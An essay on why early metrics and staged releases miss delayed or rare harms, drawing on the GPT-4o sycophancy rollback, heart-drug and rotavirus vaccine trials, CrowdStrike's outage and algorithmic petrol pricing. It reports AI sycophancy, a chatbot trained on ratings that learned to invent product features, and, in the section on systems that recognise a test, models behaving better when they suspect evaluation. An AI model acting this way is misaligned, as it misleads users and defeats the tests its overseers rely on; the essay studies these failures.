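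Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. The A/B test, on a small number of users, also looked good. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update based on the good test results, despite a few testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

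OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could tell that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try updates early if they opt in. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. That seems right in this case, but it is hard to know how much weight testers' doubts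 deserve in general, because OpenAI does not say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

### What the trial measured

OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how they use the product. A more helpful model and a more flattering one would both do well on these measures, so the good results were weak evidence that the update had made the model more helpful rather than more flattering. The thumbs ratings were especially weak evidence because the update had trained the model to earn them. This is close to reward hacking, which can happen without anyone intending it. The small trial also worked like a canary release, in which a few users get a new version first, but a canary release protects other users only if the trial records the fault.

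OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is only part of the explanation, because flattery is visible in an answer as soon as the model writes it, and OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of wide use. A test that scored answers for flattery might have caught it before the launch, without waiting for longer-term feedback.

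The consequences of flattery take longer to appear. Suppose a chatbot praises someone's plan to leave a job and open a shop. The user may press thumbs-up within a minute, but it could take two years to find out whether the shop makes money. In an A/B test lasting a few weeks, this conversation would count as a success either way. OpenAI's accounts give no figures on what happened to people who followed the withdrawn model's advice, so they don't show how much lasting harm it did.

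When the outcome that matters comes late, people usually rely on a proxy outcome, a stand-in they can measure sooner. Doctors call this a surrogate endpoint. For example, they might judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because finding out whether patients live longer takes much more time.

### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

A proxy can predict an outcome very well and still mislead us about a treatment. For example, people often have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, without verified evidence that this prevented sudden deaths.

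The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice in heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to stay on their drug or take a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown a good result on the proxy.

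The researchers stopped giving patients two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This was about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The third drug, moricizine, had a similar result in the second part of the trial.

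An invented example shows how the proxy could have been so misleading. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have badly damaged hearts. Of these, 80% have frequent extra beats and 10% die within a year. In the other half, 20% have frequent extra beats and 2% die. The beats are a sign of damage but do no harm themselves:

| | Patients | Deaths within a year | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 500 | 42 | 8.4% |
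| Few extra beats | 500 | 18 | 3.6% |

Patients with frequent extra beats are more than twice as likely to die, so the proxy is a good predictor. If all 500 of these patients take a drug that stops the beats completely, a doctor who relies on the proxy will expect deaths to fall from 42 to 18. But the drug hasn't repaired anyone's heart, so there will still be 42 deaths. If the drug also kills 3% of patients in some other way, there will be about 57.

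The real drugs probably did cause harm themselves. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017), a review of trials of heart-rhythm drugs, mentions the theory that the drugs slowed the heart's electrical signal, making it easier for the signal to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. The mechanism is still uncertain. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's results to patients with other heart conditions, for whom there is no direct evidence that flecainide is as dangerous.

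### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

Researchers can reduce the risk by using several early measures together. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, worked out how to combine them and when the result is valid. The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to show the late outcome, and the other from older records that include the early measures and the late outcome but not the treatment. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the older records would lead us to expect:

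index(s, x) = average late outcome for people with early results s and background x

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Suppose a school authority wants to know whether smaller classes would help more pupils finish school. In an experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 point higher. If these relationships are simple and additive, the estimated effect on graduation is

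(4 × 0.5) + (2 × 1) = 4 percentage points

The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that the experiment was fair, which random assignment ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. More precisely, once researchers know someone's early results and background, knowing whether that person had the treatment should not help them predict the late outcome any better. The third is that the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both datasets.

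Surrogacy is the hardest of these to defend. Smaller classes might also make pupils more confident or better behaved, which could affect their later lives without showing up in test scores. Researchers can't check for this with the two data sets, because they don't know both the treatment and the late outcome for anyone in them. In the invented heart example, an index based on extra beats would predict that the drug prevents 24 deaths, when it causes 15. Measuring more things early on makes surrogacy more plausible, but only if one of those measurements detects the harmful effect.

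Even if the treatment works entirely through the early measures, something else may distort the relationship between those measures and the long-term outcome in the older records. People with a lot of free time may use a website heavily this week and still be using it next year. A feature that makes others use it more this week doesn't give them more free time, so the index will exaggerate the feature's long-term effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can even raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

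Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California, where they had nine years of results to check it against. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used records from three other sites to build an index from participants' employment, earnings and welfare payments. With only the first six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed such tests for particular kinds of programme. The library would not help much with a new kind of programme, because someone would first have to wait for its long-term results.

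### How often early results mislead online

Technology companies run so many A/B tests that they have some idea how often early results are wrong. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results.

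Two months is still quite short, though, and the experts thought that reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
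| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

Making a chatbot more flattering is also a change in quality, so the 95% figure is little reassurance here. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies tend to stop a test early if the results look bad, which leaves less evidence about how harmful changes develop. Published reversals may also be unusual cases that people found interesting enough to write up.

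Companies can make a proxy less reliable by trying to raise it directly. One workshop participant described a company that finds people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, more people will be active that day, but their activity may no longer predict whether they will stay. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company can run only a few to check its proxies.

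### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to ask people for their opinion once they know how the advice turned out. This would be slow and sometimes dangerous with real advice, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences in *RLHS*. They trained small language models to advise shoppers, who were played by another language model. In a typical case, the shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the features of three televisions. The shopper talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy and rates the service.

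Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots on ratings that the simulated shopper gave straight after the conversation, and others on ratings it gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. They then scored the real value of each decision. A product that lacked the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, with a lower score if the shopper paid more than necessary.

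In one set of results, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of the decisions was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on later ratings instead gave an average satisfaction score of 0.41 and an average value of 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways, half with each. After deciding, buyers learned whether the product really met their needs:

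| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the first row would have found almost no difference between the chatbots and slightly favoured the one that misled people.

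This can help even if the simulation is imperfect. Its result doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. When Liang and colleagues used a much smaller model to simulate the outcomes, the value of the decisions fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

But a shop is easy to simulate, because a table already lists which televisions have 8K resolution. To simulate the consequences of leaving a job, a model would have to predict years of someone's life. If it wrongly predicted that most new shops succeed, people would give good ratings to advice to open one, and training would make that advice more common. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. For advice like this, people using their method would have to judge the simulator instead of the chatbot.

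### When users never learn the outcome

Companies might worry less about misleading proxies if users gradually stopped trusting bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users do. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

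In the third of their experiments, the researchers chose at random which students would learn the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth question, they picked one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students changed their minds and accepted it:

| | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
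|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers trusted the unreliable chatbot much less. Those who did not learn them followed it at least as often as the reliable one (48% versus 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). In an earlier experiment, which gave no feedback and used questions that students were unsure about, about 90% followed the chatbot whatever its record, even though students rated the chatbot that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right.

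The students' trust in the chatbot was generally high before they had seen any good results, and it fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A good record can also be dangerous. The top row of the table shows that two-thirds of the students who had seen the chatbot be right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer.

These were short conversations with students, and the chatbot was deliberately trying to persuade them, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary use. But ordinary users often have even less evidence for judging a chatbot's answers. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take years to arrive, a failed job application can have many causes, and some personal and political questions never get a clear answer.

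### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Researchers have since followed users of flattering chatbots beyond a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

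People found the flattering chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks. But they were less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, though they spent as much time with others as before. The researchers think the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison.

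In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without being told which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI proposed letting users choose a chatbot's personality, but given these preferences, that may do little to reduce sycophancy.

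OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might not be enough either, because people in the three-week study were still happy with the flattering chatbot at the end. The researchers noticed a downside only because they also asked about the other people in the users' lives. The difference was small, about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and general well-being was no worse than with the neutral chatbot. Nobody yet knows whether the effect grows or fades over years of use.

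## A software update, a vaccine and the limits of releasing in stages

Staged exposure means widening the use of a system step by step, with a check before each step. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group of users first, but the trial didn't measure flattery. Even a trial that measures the right thing can miss a harm if it is too small or too short. A small first stage would almost certainly have caught a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024. But a vaccine that passed its phased trials in the 1990s turned out to harm roughly one child in 10,000, which the trials were too small to show.

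### An update that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small configuration update to make Falcon look for new attack techniques. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

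CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Until that day, every such rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so Falcon never tried to read one. One of the new rules required a specific value there. When Falcon tried to read it, it ran past the end of its list of 20 values and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules had approved this rule because it was also built to expect 21 values.

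CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the success of four earlier updates of the same type as one reason the company trusted the new one. But that success was almost no evidence about this fault, because the earlier updates' rules had a wildcard in the last field and would have worked with or without the fault.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It sent configuration updates to all customers at once because it used them to respond quickly to new attacks. Customers are less well protected while they wait for an update, but an hour's delay would have been more than enough to catch this fault. The crash came the next time Windows sent Falcon a common type of notification, so a first stage of a few hundred computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

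Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online.

### How engineers run a staged release

In a canary release, engineers give the new version to a small part of a service and compare it with the rest, the control group. If the new version does much worse, they roll it back to the old one. Otherwise they extend it to more users. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. This small increase is easy to miss in the overall figures, so engineers need to count errors separately for each version.

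Engineers also have to decide how large each stage should be and how long to wait before the next. Apple lets app developers release an update over seven days, to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users with automatic updates. Apple picks these users at random, and developers can pause the release for up to 30 days at a time. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends that the first stage last between a few hours and a day. This is enough to notice a fivefold rise in crashes, but engineers need the larger stages to find subtler problems.

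Google warns that a canary run at a quiet time of day may miss faults that appear only under heavy load. It also advises engineers to use no more than about a dozen measures, because each one can raise false alarms, and people who get too many of these alarms may start to ignore the canary.

Since the crash, CrowdStrike has run canary tests on its configuration updates, then released them to successively larger groups of customers, waiting after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates.

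### Checking the data again and again

Engineers want to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so they tend to keep checking the results. But an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if they run it once. If they repeat it at ten evenly spaced points as the data build up, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. One simple remedy is to set the false alarm rate at 0.5% for each of the ten checks, which keeps the total below 5% but makes real faults harder to detect.

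In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe a better method, a sequential test they developed at Netflix. It keeps the total false alarm rate below a chosen limit even if engineers check after every new observation. They can therefore stop a release early if it has a large fault, though a small fault takes longer to detect. They can also end the test once the data show that any remaining difference is too small to matter. Otherwise, a canary with nothing wrong might run forever.

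The Netflix test compares the whole range of results, not just the average. Suppose the old version starts every film in 2 seconds, and the new one starts 90% of films in 1 second and the other 10% in 11 seconds. Both versions take 2 seconds on average, but the new one will annoy many more people.

Companies can also automate the decision to continue a release. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) combines a sequential test, which alerts engineers to a fault so they can reverse the release, with an algorithm that sets how quickly to extend it.

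### When a stage is too small

Suppose a new version harms each user with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n users is harmed is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a first stage of 10,000 users has a 63% chance of producing at least one case. If it affects one in 100,000, the chance is only 9.5%, so a first stage of this size will usually produce no cases. If the company then releases the version to 100 million people, it will harm about 1,000 of them.

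Later stages have a better chance. The table follows Apple's schedule for an app with a million users on automatic updates, and assumes that any harm appears as soon as a user gets the update:

| Day | Users with the update | Chance of at least one case, 1-in-10,000 harm | Chance of at least one case, 1-in-100,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 3 | 50,000 | 99% | 39% |
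| 4 | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 5 | 200,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 6 | 500,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If a harm affects a fraction p of users, a company needs about 3/p users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which is the rule of three in reverse. That means 30,000 users for a one-in-10,000 harm and 300,000 for a one-in-100,000 harm.

These figures are optimistic for three reasons. They treat each user as a separate trial, but if a fault affects only one rare model of computer, 10,000 users without that model will never reveal it. Some effects appear only when a large part of a market uses the same system. And the formula gives the chance that a case occurs, which helps only if somebody recognises it as a result of the new version.

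Recognising a case is much harder when the same thing also happens for other reasons. Let b be the background rate, meaning how often the harm occurs without the new version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (2b + p) / p²

If the background rate is 5 in 10,000 and the new version adds 1 in 10,000, each group needs about 680,000 people to detect the increase. If there were no background cases, 30,000 users would probably be enough to produce a case that anyone could recognise.

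Delayed harms are even harder to detect. If only a fraction f of the cases appear before the stage ends, the chance of seeing one falls to 1 − (1 − fp)ⁿ. Suppose a harm is equally likely to appear on any of the 100 days after someone starts using a product. Only 7% of the cases will appear during a seven-day stage, so with 10,000 users the chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 harm drops from 63% to about 7%. Adding users can make up for this, but only if some cases appear within the seven days.

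### RotaShield

Vaccine developers also work in stages, usually giving a new vaccine to a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands before they apply for a licence. RotaShield, which US regulators licensed in August 1998, went through trials of this kind. It protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The virus was then killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide, but only about 20 in the United States.

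The trials had given a slight hint that the vaccine might cause intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. It sometimes requires surgery. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, by the US public health agency CDC, reports five cases among 10,054 infants who received one of several rotavirus vaccines in 27 trials, and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. Even if the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would occur among vaccinated infants about 39% of the time. As a precaution, the maker listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and official advisers asked for monitoring after the launch.

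Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself in the trials. If it caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, the trials had about an even chance of including at least one case caused by the vaccine. Doctors would have had no way to distinguish that case from a natural one.

Even 1.5 million doses did not make the problem obvious. By July 1999 doctors and others had reported 15 cases in vaccinated infants to the national monitoring system. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared these reports with the natural rate in New York, 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce about 15 cases in the week after a dose:

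1.5 million doses × (7/365) years × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

Of the infants vaccinated before June, 11 were reported to have fallen ill within a week of a dose. The real number was probably higher, because people do not report every case to a voluntary system. Without allowing for unreported cases, the reports suggested that the vaccine was harmless.

CDC also had early results from a Californian health insurer and from Minnesota. In the week after vaccination, both showed a rate of around 300 cases per 100,000 infants a year, several times the natural rate. These figures came from only one case in California and three in Minnesota, and neither study could establish an increase. CDC still recommended in July that doctors postpone vaccination, because all three sources suggested an increase and more data would soon arrive. The next rotavirus season was also at least four months away in most of the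 country, so waiting would do little harm.

That caution was justified. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) investigated cases in 19 states in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a later review, puts the final estimate at one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. The CDC found that the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose. But all five cases among vaccinated infants in the original trials had followed a second or third dose, so the early hint may have been mostly coincidence. The maker withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

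### A trial of 70,000 infants

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not cause the same problem. In *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of them Merck researchers, explain how they designed the trial.

They planned for at least 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, but expected only about four natural cases in each group during the weeks after the doses. If RotaTeq caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, the vaccine group would have about seven cases and the placebo group four. If the vaccine had no effect, the vaccine group would still have at least seven of 11 cases 27% of the time.

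The researchers therefore designed the trial to keep background cases from hiding a real effect. They gave the first dose at 6 to 12 weeks of age, when intussusception is naturally uncommon. They also analyzed the week after each of the three doses separately, because most of RotaShield's cases had appeared in that period. In those three weeks, fewer than one natural case was likely among the 30,000 vaccinated infants, so a cluster would stand out. Staff contacted families on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose, and completed follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

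After each confirmed case, an independent board learned whether the infant had received the vaccine and checked the totals. It could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccine group had significantly more cases. Unlike the Netflix engineers, the researchers made no correction for these repeated checks, because they were more worried about missing a real harm than about stopping for a false alarm. In their simulations, the trial had a 6% chance of being stopped if the vaccine was harmless and at least an 85% chance if it had RotaShield's pattern of risk.

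The trial was extended to about 70,000 infants because the results from the first 60,000 did not meet the criteria for ending it. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.4 to 6.4. These results showed that a risk as large as RotaShield's was unlikely, but they could not rule out a smaller one.

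There was in fact a smaller risk. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* (Burke, Tate and Parashar, 2021) reports that RotaTeq and a rival vaccine, Rotarix, were each tested in a trial of 60,000 to 70,000 infants, too few to detect a risk below one extra case per 10,000. After launch, studies in several countries found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines because the benefits were much larger. RotaTeq had reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5%.

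Stopping a release can also do harm. Parents and doctors in the United States could treat most severe rotavirus infections with fluids, so withdrawing RotaShield there was reasonable. In a country where rotavirus killed many more children, one bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants might have been worth accepting, but new vaccines did not reach the market until 2006.

### AI models released in stages

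The best-known early example in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released two larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI delayed the larger versions to see how people misused the smaller ones and to give outside researchers time to study the risks.

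By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. These findings were useful, but the fact that a weaker model wasn't misused is limited evidence about a stronger one, and people who spread fake news have no reason to report how they wrote it. OpenAI also couldn't have undone any stage of the release, because anyone could keep a copy of the published model. By August, two graduates of Brown University had already released their own version of the full model.

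Companies that run a model on their own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. But they can't undo what people have already done with it, which matters more as models become able to find ways to break into other software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare for the model's ability to find security flaws, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

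By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were now finding flaws faster than people could verify, disclose and fix them. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

This stage gave defenders a head start and showed how much work they had to do. It was much weaker evidence of how often the public would misuse the model, because Anthropic had chosen partners who wanted to fix flaws. In the detection formula, p was close to zero for these partners but could be higher for everyone else. Apple avoids this problem by choosing users at random, but a random sample of the public could include the attackers that Anthropic was trying to keep out.

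OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was far quicker. The company began with selected cybersecurity and business customers (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A day later it was extending the model to Business and Pro subscribers (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A day is long enough to notice an outage or an obvious fault, but not to learn whether the model is giving people bad career advice. Later that month OpenAI pulled another model release after widespread security worries, which probably delayed GPT-6.1, according to Hale (*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026).

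### Systems that recognise a test

A vaccine has the same effect on a child whether or not the child is in a trial, but an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Suppose a system does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, but never when it recognises a test. Let r be the share of test tasks that it recognises. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n test tasks is then

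1 − (1 − (1 − r) / 1,000)ⁿ

In 10,000 test tasks, a system that never recognises a test is almost certain to fail at least once. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the chance of seeing a failure falls to 9.5%. If it recognises all of them, the chance is zero, however many tests are run.

Language models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC (the ranking score from the radiotherapy example) of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that models can often tell tests from real use when asked, but it doesn't show that they act on the difference.

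OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 2025 they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the edited version treated the situation as a test and more common if it didn't. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model recognising the tests, and might not carry over to real use.

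A staged release has an advantage over laboratory tests because the first users bring real tasks, and their requests may look much like later ones. That advantage shrinks if the early users are all security researchers, or if the system can read in the news that access to it is still restricted. An early stage may also give the system few chances to do serious damage. A system that would misbehave only when it controlled something important could pass every stage without that control.

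## Petrol pricing software whose effect appeared only when rivals used it too

The calculations for staged releases treated each user as a separate trial. But some effects depend on how many other people use the same system, and a trial on a few users can't show them, however long or careful it is. German petrol stations are a well-documented case. Profit margins did not change when only one of two local rivals seemed to have adopted pricing software, but they rose by roughly a third when both seemed to have adopted it.

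Interference occurs when one person's or firm's outcome depends on whether others also received the system. Suppose 1,000 commuters use a motorway that takes 30 minutes however busy it is, and a navigation app suggests a back road to some of them. The back road takes 20 minutes when empty, and each driver who uses it slows everyone on it slightly. With n drivers, it takes

20 + n/50 minutes

| Drivers who get the tip | Time on the back road | Effect on each driver |
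|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2 minutes | 9.8 minutes saved |
| 250 | 25 minutes | 5 minutes saved |
| 500 | 30 minutes | none |
| 1,000 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes lost |

A developer who tests the tip on ten drivers will find that it saves almost ten minutes. Repeating the test on a hundred mornings will make that estimate more precise. But if the developer sends the tip to all 1,000 drivers, each will arrive ten minutes later than before. A staged release would catch this mistake, because the saving shrinks at every stage and drivers notice the same day. But in Germany, the effect of the pricing software took about a year to appear.

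### How researchers found the software

The software sets a station's prices using data such as its past sales, its costs, the weather and its rivals' prices. Vendors say little about how it works. One vendor estimated that 80–90% of station owners leave its default operation unchanged, so most owners could judge it only by the results.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins after the software became widely available in Germany in 2017. German stations have to report each price change to a public authority within a minute. The data cover 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018, according to an earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The researchers calculated each station's margin as its price without value-added tax minus the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage area.

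Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in their summary of the accepted paper in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers used four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to changes in the oil price, and how strongly it reacted to changes in the local weather. For each measure, they found the week that best divided the station's record into before and after. A station counted as an adopter if these weeks fell within four weeks of each other for at least two measures. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

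This is indirect evidence, because a new manager or a new competitor could also make a station change its prices faster. The timing makes software the more likely explanation, but nobody can confirm it for a particular station. A German trade magazine had reported that software from the Danish company a2i was available in Germany that summer, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there.

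Stations that adopt the software may also have better managers, so their margins might have risen without it. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it to estimate its effect, reasoning that headquarters encourage and subsidise new technology. Suppose 40% of one brand's stations adopt and 10% of another's do, and average margins rise by 0.3 cents a litre more at the first brand. If the software alone explains the difference, it raised adopters' margins by an average of 0.3/(0.4 − 0.1) = 1 cent a litre. The estimate would be wrong if the first brand had also told its stations to compete less on price.

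### What happened to margins

Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. But stations with no local rival gained nothing detectable, and in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. The 2021 draft gives these results for the smallest markets:

| Local market | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | None detectable |
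| Two stations, one of which adopts | None detectable |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

In all versions of the study, margins rose only where local rivals had all adopted the software, but the size of the increase is less certain. A 2020 draft put it at 28%, according to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021). Clark and Ershov give "almost 40 percent" for markets where all the stations adopted, and the notice for a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%.

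In the 2021 draft, margins did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. A trial at one station would therefore have shown no change in its margin if its rival did not use the software, even over several years. A six-month trial at both stations would have shown no change either.

The software seems to have caused the rise by weakening competition. If it had worked by predicting demand or wholesale prices better, stations without rivals should have gained too, and they did not. Where two rival stations had both adopted it, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its increases.

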